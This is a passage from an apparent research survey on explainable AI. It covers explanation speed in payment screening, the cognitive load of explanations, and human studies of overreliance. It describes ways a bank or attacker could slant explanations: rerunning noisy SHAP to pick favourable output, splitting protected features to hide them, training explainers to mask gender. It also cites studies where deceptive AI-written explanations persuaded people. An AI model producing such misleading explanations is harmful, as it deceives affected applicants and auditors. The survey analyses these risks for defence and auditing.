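The two slowest methods were also the least repeatable, because they rely on sampling. The PDF data have 135 features and the phishing data only 38, which helps explain why both methods did much worse on PDFs. SHAP took a fifth of a second to explain a suspicious PDF, and running it again would give mostly different features. For network intrusions, xNIDS, an explanation method designed for that task, took about two hours to process the test set, while SHAP took five minutes and XSEC under five seconds.

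GRAIL, a method from Menadjiev and colleagues, explains AI decisions about heart recordings by crediting named parts of a heartbeat, such as the sharp spike when the main chambers contract. It tests how much each part matters by replacing it with a realistic alternative, which takes 17.9 seconds per beat. At 60 beats a minute, a monitor using GRAIL would fall 17 beats further behind with every explanation. The amortised version, GRAIL-FAST, is about 1,000 times faster and would easily keep up.

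But GRAIL-FAST is much less faithful. Menadjiev and colleagues compared the importance attributed to each part with how much the model's output changed when they replaced that part. The rank correlation was 0.872 for the full method and 0.556 for GRAIL-FAST. They describe the fast version as tracking the full one on real data, which seems generous given the size of the drop. The fast version's attributions still summed exactly to the output, so checking the sum would not reveal the loss of faithfulness.

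*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that screens 4.2 million card transactions a day, using a model with 250 trees and 87 features. The bank allows 200 ms in total for each transaction. The paper gives typical times of under 50 ms for TreeSHAP, about 80 ms for LIME and about 100 ms for a counterfactual, but these were not measured at the bank. The TreeSHAP figure looks very cautious. Wettenstein and colleagues explained 1,000 records in 0.021 seconds, using a model with 100 trees of the same depth. At that rate per tree, one server could explain the bank's whole day of transactions in about four minutes, although each explanation would take longer if requests were handled singly rather than in batches.

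### A budget for an instant payment

In the EU, banks must complete instant euro transfers within ten seconds. In *KONTOGRAPH*, Abolfadl (2026) built a money-laundering detector for these payments and set himself a limit of 200 ms for the whole decision. He tested it on simulated payments, using a laptop processor without a graphics card. A search that removes past payments one after another to find which ones caused an alarm took 575.6 ms, while a network trained to imitate the search took 2.38 ms.

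For each stage, the table shows the time within which the detector finished 99% of payments. The last column is a suggested split of the 200 ms. Its allowances are generous because a working bank would have more traffic and slower databases.

| Stage | Measured, 99th percentile | Suggested allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the account's features | 4.67 ms | 40 ms |
| Scoring the payment | 1.78 ms | 20 ms |
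| Single-pass explanation | 1.87 ms | 30 ms |
| Counterfactual | 3.59 ms | 30 ms |
| Network delays and reserve | not measured | 80 ms |

The two explanation times make explanations look faster than they are. Up to 1% of the 2,000 payments, or 20, could have taken longer than the times shown. The detector explained only the 98 payments that raised an alert, so those 20 could be about a fifth of the explained payments. The time budget still leaves plenty of room.

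Abolfadl could not tell whether the fast explanations were good. In the 57 cases he compared, the two methods' top five payments overlapped by 90%, but their rankings were uncorrelated. Neither result means much, because the typical case had only one past payment to rank.

Few explanations have to be produced within such a short time limit. If the bank blocks a payment automatically, nobody reads the explanation during those 200 ms. The explanation has to come before the decision only when a person will use it to decide, such as an analyst choosing whether to release a payment, and an analyst can wait several seconds. Mestre and colleagues suggest running SHAP on every transaction, calculating counterfactuals only for disputes and cases under review, and extracting a surrogate once a week. *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) describes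 a system that has to decide within 50 ms and runs SHAP only on anomalies about which it is very uncertain. This saves time but leaves confident refusals unexplained, even though a model that discriminates can be very confident.

If the bank explains a decision later, it has to save the inputs and the exact model when it makes the decision. Otherwise it may explain a different model, or choose a more convenient one. Abolfadl's system logs the model version and, when there is one, the explanation. Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. The bank could still log a false explanation, and it could rebuild the whole chain unless an outsider keeps a recent fingerprint.

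Even a routine file conversion can cause a mismatch between a model's decisions and their explanations. When Abolfadl exported a tree model to another format, the average score changed by less than one ten-millionth. But the alert threshold was very low, and rounding pushed 774 of 303,129 payments over it, raising the number of alerts by 12%. A bank that ran one version and explained the other would have explained the wrong decision for those 774 payments.

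### What speed costs in robustness

When an explanation method relies on sampling, taking fewer samples saves time but makes the explanations noisier, and a dishonest bank can exploit the noise. Suppose gender and income contribute equally to a refusal, so sampling noise decides which ranks first. If the bank runs the explanation five times, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one result that ranks income first, and it can send the applicant that one.

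The defences against manipulation mostly add evaluations. The times below assume 1 ms per evaluation and no batching.

| Safeguard | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad with 50 copies | 50, each with a backward pass | at least 0.05 s |
| Jin and colleagues' stability estimate | 150 | 0.15 s |
| Carmichael and Scheirer's check for a second model | about 1,000 | 1 s |
| Levine and colleagues' certificate | 8,192, each with a backward pass | at least 8 s |

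Only the first two fit into 200 ms, and the second would use most of it. Batching on a graphics card could bring the third under 200 ms for a small model. But none of them has to run before the payment goes through, and an auditor could run all four overnight on a sample of the day's decisions.

Amortised explainers have a different weakness. They give the same explanation every time for a given record, which removes sampling noise, but that explanation can be wrong. *OperatorSHAP* also mentions the risk of false explanations. An explainer learns from typical records, so it is likely to be least reliable on unusual ones, which are often the cases a fraud analyst wants explained.

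Because the explainer is a separate network, it gives an attacker another target. An outsider could look for a small change to a record that misleads the explainer without changing the decision. The bank trains the explainer, so it could go further and add a penalty for giving gender any credit. The correction for the total would then spread gender's share over all the features, so the attributions would still add up.

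No one appears to have published a test of either attack on a separately trained explainer such as FastSHAP. The closest test is in *HarsanyiNet* (2023), which describes a classifier that calculates its Shapley values in the same pass as its prediction. The test altered inputs to make the classifier give wrong answers and measured how far the Shapley values moved. It doesn't show whether someone could change the explanation without changing the prediction, so nobody should assume that amortised explainers are robust.

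Comparing a random sample of the fast explanations with slow ones would at least reveal widespread errors. If 1% of a bank's explanations were badly wrong, 300 random checks would find at least one of them with 95% probability. At 2,000 evaluations per check and 1 ms per evaluation, the checks would take ten minutes. They would probably miss an attack on a handful of chosen cases, so the bank should also recalculate the explanation whenever a customer disputes a decision. However, the comparison can't expose a model designed to mislead explanation methods. If the fast explainer was trained on the outputs of one of Slack and colleagues' scaffolded models, the fast and slow explanations could agree and both be false.

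## How much explanation can a person take in?

A person may need half a minute to read an explanation that took a computer two milliseconds to produce. The reader has to keep parts of it in working memory, which holds information while someone thinks. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items at once. Later estimates are lower, and the usability specialist Nielsen, in *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*, tells designers to plan for four.

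An item can contain more than one fact. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. The nine letters become three items, or chunks, but only for someone who already knows the abbreviations.

People also have limited time and attention. A fraud analyst with a queue of alerts can't spend five minutes on each one, and someone studying one part of a screen can miss something odd in another.

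### Cognitive load and the rule of seven

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands of a person's limited working memory. John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the late 1980s from research on problem solving, and argued that better teaching materials could reduce the load on learners. Laws of UX's *Cognitive Load*, a guide for designers, distinguishes between intrinsic load, which comes from the task, and extraneous load, which comes from distracting or unnecessary parts of the design. For a loan officer, weighing an applicant's income against their debts is intrinsic load, while working out what a column called "DTI_R2" means is extraneous. Nielsen argues against simply minimising load, because some of it is unavoidable and some is the effort of learning a system, which makes later visits easier.

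Researchers measure mental load by asking people how hard a task felt, timing them, testing what they remember, or using sensors that record skin conductance or brain activity. These measures can give different results. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of chart and found that reading times and recall differed between them, but people's ratings of their effort did not. The average rating was 5.77 out of 7, so perhaps everyone found the task too demanding for the ratings to show a difference.

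Miller's number limits what people can hold in mind, so it doesn't justify a rule that an explanation should list at most seven features. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) applies the limit to a table row with 500 columns, arguing that someone who reads the columns one by one soon exceeds it. Nobody can take in such a row at a glance, but a reader can look back at a column instead of remembering it. A reader can easily check whether gender is among 20 bars in a chart, but may struggle to combine even four features in their head.

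### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Lage and colleagues tested which features of an explanation take people the most time to process. They invented aliens with unfamiliar food preferences and illnesses so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw a short set of if-then rules and answered questions about what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether the answer would change if one fact changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and answered without long pauses.

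The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time for a correct answer.

| Change to the explanation | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Writing the concepts out in place instead of defining them separately | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

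A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. A bank's letter might define "strained finances" as high debts or a missed payment, then use the term in two later rules. Each such concept took about as long to process as five or six extra lines. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. The published p-values show clear effects of extra lines and terms for medicines but not for recipes, although the paper's text reports the reverse.

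None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably slowed them down instead. Working analysts may not have the extra time. Going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds, or 80 minutes a day for someone who checks 200 alerts. People who failed the practice questions would presumably have found the rules even harder.

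The finding about definitions is surprising, because a short name for a complicated idea ought to help. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. The result also fits Miller's example, since "CIA" saves effort for a reader who already knows it, but a label invented for one letter has to be learned first.

### When more detail hides the odd case

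*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula, which added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. Because the formula was the model itself rather than a post-hoc explanation, it was certain to be faithful. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features, and the two models' predictions agreed on nearly all the apartments.

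In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. In both experiments, people who saw all eight features of the formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

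Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, but largely disappeared among those who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. These results support the distraction explanation, though all four experiments used the same kind of model and the same task.

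### Bars, curves and rules

The number of features is a poor measure of an explanation's size if some features need a whole graph. Abdul and colleagues counted what people see instead. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points, which divide it into three sections. From the reading times of 305 people, they estimated that load is proportional to

$$C + 1.83\,S + 0.69\,B$$

where $C$ is the number of sections in all the curves, $S$ is the number of straight-line graphs and $B$ is the number of bars. An explanation with one four-section curve and five bars scores 7.4, while six such curves score 24. The formula is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it accounted for about a third of the variation in reading time. It also gives a straight line more weight than one section of a curve. Abdul and colleagues suggest that people take in several sections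 of a curve together. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, likewise treat the number of kinks in a curve as a possible source of complexity.

Their program, COGAM, looks for models that mix curves and bars. It straightens or removes the least useful curves and keeps the others. On some datasets, a mixed model was as accurate as one made entirely of curves and had about the same estimated load as one made of bars. On others, reducing the load also reduced accuracy.

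They then compared the three kinds of explanation for a model of house prices with 12 features. People read and remembered the mixed charts about as well as the bars, and better than a full set of curves. But when people had to work out how much changing one feature would change a price, they did best with the curves, worst with the bars, and in between with the mixed charts. A short explanation can therefore be easier to read but less useful for the question people have. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who tried to take part passed a test of reading charts, so much of the public might struggle with all three.

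An explanation can also take the form of rules, such as a decision tree. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed 340 people a list of weights, a decision tree or both. Over 27,600 trials in total, the participants predicted a model's answer or changed one feature to reverse it. Weights helped most with wine quality, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where they didn't. People found the tree harder to use from memory than on the screen. They also did worse at reversing an answer than at predicting one, as in Lage and colleagues' experiment.

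### Recent trials and conflicting results

Explanations sometimes help without making a task feel harder. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary machine to make a soft-boiled egg. A program suggested settings using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier attempts to choose what to try next. Each person did the task both without an explanation and with one, given as a bar chart, rules or a paragraph of text. All three formats helped people succeed in fewer attempts, and none increased the workload they reported.

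The explanation showed people which settings to adjust and which to leave alone, so they had less work to do. Chakraborty and colleagues found no difference between the formats, but with about 70 people per format they could have missed a small one.

A study of loan decisions had a less encouraging result. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each judge eight loan applications. One group worked alone, and another saw a model's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation each (similar past cases, SHAP values, a rule or three counterfactuals). None of the explanations improved participants' accuracy at the significance threshold Cau and Spano had set for the main test, a p-value below 0.01.

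The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that counterfactuals improved accuracy. That result comes from a later, exploratory analysis and needs to be confirmed in a new trial. People also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP charts. A high confidence score from the model did clearly reduce the load people reported, whether or not the model was right.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images in five stages. The clinicians first worked alone, and then the system added, in turn, a diagnosis, probabilities, the tumour's location, and a location marked with levels of confidence. Some of these additions raised the clinicians' stress. Since everyone went through the stages in the same order, fatigue or practice could have affected the results. In a larger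 study, *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) tested 271 prospective physicians. Rezaeian and colleagues report that this study used chest X-rays and found that cognitive load depended on the explanation method.

A single score for the size of an explanation would make such results easier to compare. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) calculated an "explanation information load" for six kinds of support in a diabetes meal-planning task, with 18 people in each group. The scores did not predict well which kinds improved accuracy. Confidence levels and a chart of past performance both scored 0.602, but only confidence levels clearly improved accuracy. Visual explanations scored 1.749 and also improved it, while asking users for feedback scored 1.204 and did not.

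Even these results are uncertain, because the paper's abstract and results section are inconsistent. According to the abstract, text explanations led to an improvement, but the results section reports no improvement for text and a significant one for visual explanations, so designers shouldn't choose a format based on this evidence.

### Ways to shorten an explanation

The simplest method is to limit the number of features, as LIME does. A better method is often to group them first. A bank could add up the contributions of an applicant's overdraft, car loan and card balance under "existing debts". If the attributions sum to the model's output, grouping them doesn't change the total. Karolczak and Stefanowski want to go further and explain decisions by typical combinations of a few related features, which people could recognise as one idea. They have not tested this with users, and Lage and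 colleagues' results suggest that the groups must be ones readers already know. Grouping can also hide a conflict, since contributions of +0.05 and −0.05 add up to zero.

A contrastive explanation is shorter because it covers only the differences between the actual decision and an alternative. It might compare a refused applicant with someone the bank approved, or with the same applicant a year ago. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) compared six styles of explanation in written scenarios, including a refused loan. Contrastive explanations were not generally the most popular or the easiest to understand, though researchers often assume that people prefer them. Preferences depended on the person, the situation and the cognitive load. Participants only rated the explanations, and their ratings don't show whether they had understood the decision.

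Another approach is to show a short explanation and let the reader ask for more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's formula until someone requests it, but they did not test this. This approach would suit an analyst who needs the details only for unusual cases. It is riskier for a refused applicant, who may not know what to ask for. A bank could also put an embarrassing feature on a page that few people open.

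The explanation could also depend on the reader's expertise. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose that generative AI should adapt its explanations to the reader and control how much information appears at once. They based these proposals on existing theory and on work with six nursing staff and six AI experts, but did not run a trial.

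It is unclear which differences between readers matter. Cau and Spano found no difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people who enjoy demanding mental work and people who don't. The ability to read charts may matter more, since many people failed Abdul and colleagues' test. If a language model rewrites the explanation for each reader, someone has to check that every version is still faithful.

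### Cutting 20 features to three

Suppose a bank's model gives a typical applicant a default risk of 0.30 and another applicant 0.80. The bank refuses anyone above 0.78. SHAP divides the 0.50 difference among 20 features.

| Features | Raised the risk by | Lowered the risk by |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.18 | |
| Existing debts | 0.12 | |
| A missed payment | 0.10 | |
| Five features at 0.03 each | 0.15 | |
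| Five features at 0.02 each | 0.10 | |
| One feature at 0.03 | | 0.03 |
| Six features at 0.02 each | | 0.12 |
| All 20 features | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The bank's letter lists only income, debts and the missed payment. Together they contributed 0.40 of the 0.50, so the letter seems to leave out just 20%. But the other 17 features partly cancel each other out, having raised the risk by 0.25 and lowered it by 0.15. To stop them cancelling, the bank can ignore the signs. If $K$ is the set of listed features and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, the share left out is

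$$\frac{\sum_{i\notin K}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|} = \frac{0.25+0.15}{0.65+0.15} = 0.5$$

By this measure, the letter leaves out half of the explanation. It would have to list 12 features to leave out only 20%, and few applicants would want to read that many.

The three listed features also don't account for the refusal. Their contributions raise the risk from its starting value of 0.30 to only 0.70, which is low enough for a loan. To check this properly, the bank could run the model with only those three features known and see whether it still refuses the loan.

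Suppose the five features that contributed 0.03 each are gender, title, part-time work, a career break and parental leave. None is large enough to appear in the letter, but together they contributed 0.15, more than the applicant's debts did. A bank could hide this just by keeping the five columns separate and listing only the top three features, which would look like an effort to make the letter easier to read.

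The bank can limit this problem by grouping related features before it ranks them, and by always reporting protected characteristics, however small their contribution. An outsider should set both rules before seeing the results. The letter should also give the totals for everything it leaves out:

| Line in the letter | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|
| Income | +0.18 |
| Gender and closely related facts | +0.15 |
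| Existing debts | +0.12 |
| A missed payment | +0.10 |
| 12 other features | +0.10 and −0.15 |

The last line limits what the letter can hide. The remaining features raised the risk by 0.10 in total, so none of them, alone or in combination, can have contributed more than that to the refusal. Reporting only their net effect of −0.05 would not guarantee this, because a large negative contribution could cancel out a large positive one.

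The new letter has two more lines than the old one. It would take roughly two seconds longer to read, by Lage and colleagues' estimate of about a second per line, compared with 17 seconds for the full list. The gender group might add another six seconds if the reader has to learn what it includes. These figures are rough because Lage and colleagues timed people reading rules, not lists of contributions.

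The limit applies to the SHAP values, so it holds only if those values are right. With a scaffolded model like the one Slack and colleagues built, the short letter would be as misleading as the full list.

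## Do convincing explanations lead people to accept wrong decisions?

A slanted explanation helps a bank only if it changes what readers believe or do. Lakkaraju and Bastani (*How do I fool you?*, 2019) tested this effect on law students, using a model for bail decisions.

### Leaving out what readers object to

The model predicted whether a defendant on bail would flee or commit another crime, using records of about 32,000 defendants from American state courts. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of the 37 features in the records such a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built the model to use race and gender and ignore jail time and missed court dates.

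They also wrote three sets of if-then rules that imitated the model, which also consisted of rules. Each of 41 students saw either one of these sets or the model itself, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules using all four features | 98.9% | 10% |
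| Rules using none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules using jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so 9.1% is probably one person, but the increase to 88% is too large to be due to chance. The increase happened even though the students had read a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes. Adding the features the students wanted made no difference while race and gender were still visible.

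Such rules can exist because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race. Let $L$ be how often two models disagree, $B$ the real model and $E$ the best set of rules that may use any feature. Let $B_+$ be the closest imitation of $B$ that avoids race and gender, and $E_+$ the best set of rules for $B_+$ that also avoids them. Then

$$L(E_+,B) \le L(E,B) + 2\,L(B_+,B) + \varepsilon_A$$

where $\varepsilon_A$ is the accuracy lost by describing $B_+$ without race and gender. This should be close to zero, because $B_+$ doesn't use them. If $E$ disagrees with the real model in 1% of cases and $B_+$ in 0.5%, the innocent-looking rules disagree in about 2% at most.

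Six other students could ask for different views of the model, including how it treated defendants of each race and gender. Only one of them would have trusted the model. This result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and the approach depends on the tool showing the model's behavior accurately.

### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

The law students judged a whole model, while other experiments test whether an explanation makes people believe a particular wrong answer. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate the truth of news headlines or trivia statements. Participants then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation written by GPT-3, and could change their rating. A false verdict with an explanation raised belief in false headlines more than a false verdict alone, and deceptive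 explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Being good at reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. Participants found an explanation less credible when the verdict didn't follow from it, so readers may notice bad logic more easily than an invented fact.

The trivia results need some caution. In one published example, "The black box in a plane is black" is marked as true, and the explanation that it is bright orange is marked as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so that explanation was correct.

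Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied an attacker who can change an explanation's wording but not the model or its answer. Over 200 people reported almost the same trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, since the answers differed too. But style did matter, and the most dangerous explanations sounded like an expert's, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and the kind of reasoning usual in the field. People were most vulnerable on hard tasks and in medicine and business. Younger people, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI were more vulnerable than others.

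### Accepting more advice without judging it better

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, by following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people end up right in a share $c$ of those cases and a share $r$ of the others, their overall accuracy is

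$$a\,c + (1-a)\,r$$

Suppose an explanation makes people trust an AI more whether it is right or wrong, so that they accept its correct decisions 10 percentage points more often and reject its wrong ones 10 points less often. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people's overall accuracy rises by 8 points. If it is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change. An explanation can therefore seem to improve people's judgement when it has only made them more likely to accept the decisions of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

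In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed this problem in earlier research. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with an AI's help, but the AI alone was 87% accurate. They therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

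Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task compared with showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. On beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer and 89% without one. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong. On book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, but most people could spot those mistakes without help.

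Newer experiments have mostly found similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, and did not change their accuracy. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment on real submissions to MIT Solve, a competition for social projects. The AI's recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions. Adding a written explanation made evaluators follow them more often without improving the outcome.

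*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, found a slightly better result. Explanations raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 63.9%, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among people who also saw separate advice for each type of data. The improvement came from people following the AI more often, since overruling it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. They did not become better at telling good advice from bad.

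### The 16.2% result and its revision

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people LSAT questions and visual puzzles in which a pattern has one missing panel. An AI also answered them and was right 60% of the time. On each task, one group saw a written explanation from a language model, and another saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer. "Errors caught" counts the cases in which people rejected a wrong AI answer and picked the right one.

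| Task and measure | Written explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, errors caught | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| Puzzles, right answers accepted | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Puzzles, overall accuracy | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, errors caught | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| LSAT, right answers accepted | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| LSAT, overall accuracy | 72.5% | 47.0% |

Each group had 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so the first row compares 13 errors caught out of 80 with 30 out of 80. The first version of the paper reported a highly significant difference across the groups, but it gave the same test statistic, 50.55, for errors caught as for overall accuracy, which was probably a mistake. In the revised version, the difference across the four kinds of AI support was not quite significant (p = .055). Cohen and colleagues also changed the title and now conclude that no single kind of support was consistently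 best.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came with answers from a different network, and Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles separately for each group. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The probabilities also showed the AI's second choice, which is useful to someone who doubts its first.

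A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems. Its 27 participants answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. When the AI was wrong and they had first disagreed with it, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. So there is no sign here that the explanations made people worse at catching the AI's errors.

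On the LSAT, the written explanations clearly helped. Readers can check a verbal argument against the passage, but they have to turn a verbal description of a visual pattern back into a picture first. ChatGPT-5 also commented on all four options instead of defending only its own choice. Cohen and colleagues can't tell which difference mattered, because the tasks, models and explanations all changed at once.

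### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

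The drawn route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, which was 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Written directions for the same route ("left, left, up") were no better than no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn 50 cents per maze instead of one cent.

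This is good evidence that explanations can help, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. The route contains everything needed to justify the answer, and anyone can check it against the walls. A loan officer can't check a decision this way with a SHAP chart, which may correctly show that income raised the predicted risk by 0.18, but not whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. The drawn routes also showed the AI's mistakes, which a manipulated explanation would hide.

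### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to improve photographed meals by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a swap and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion.

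| Choice of ingredient to remove | Advice shown at once | Decide first, wait or ask | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The delays reduced overreliance, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed because the delays also made people reject some good advice. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the result doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

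The experiment also complicates the argument about easy checking. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and when the AI was wrong, the most starchy one was missing from the list. People could have noticed this by glancing at the photograph, but those who saw the advice immediately rarely chose the right ingredient.

People found the designs with delays more complex, and those who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got the whole swap right 11% of the time with delays and 2% without. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, not a significant difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI advice in a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

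Showing uncertainty takes less of the reader's time. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer reviews, people who saw the AI's confidence were more accurate than the AI alone or people alone. But the confidence has to be calibrated, meaning answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. On Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and people who saw those probabilities did no better than people who saw only its answer. A bank could also inflate the confidence it reports, which would be hard to expose for refusals because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

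A third remedy is to give people evidence they can check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that link each claim in a chatbot's answer to the analysis behind it. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. People need to make this distinction to rely on AI appropriately, but the experiments measured only what they thought of the claims, not what they did with them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This doesn't show that evidence made people sceptical, because sceptical people may look for evidence more often.

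Sometimes it is better not to show people the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that seeing a model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer did not show this imbalance. But this approach requires someone to divide each decision into parts that people can judge separately.

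### Tailoring an explanation or steering its reader

Knowing what readers find convincing can help a designer make explanations easier to understand, but it also helps someone who wants to mislead them. A conscientious designer would do research like Lakkaraju and Bastani's survey of law students before deciding what to include. A good explanation for a doctor might also use statistics and the usual reasoning of the field, the style that Fan and colleagues found most dangerous.

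*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing people an explanation that supports the AI's answer when their trust in it is low. The hope is that they will reject good advice less often, without an equal increase in how often they accept bad advice. The explanation helps when their doubt is mistaken, but it may also lead them to drop a justified doubt. The system can't reliably distinguish these cases, because that would require knowing whether its own answer is right.

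Bansal and colleagues adapted explanations to the model's confidence instead. When the AI's confidence was low, people also saw an explanation for its second choice. They agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. This seems a safer basis for tailoring, because it gives readers more reason to object when the model is more likely to be wrong. A bank that tailors explanations to its readers' doubts can make its strongest case to the people who are about to object.

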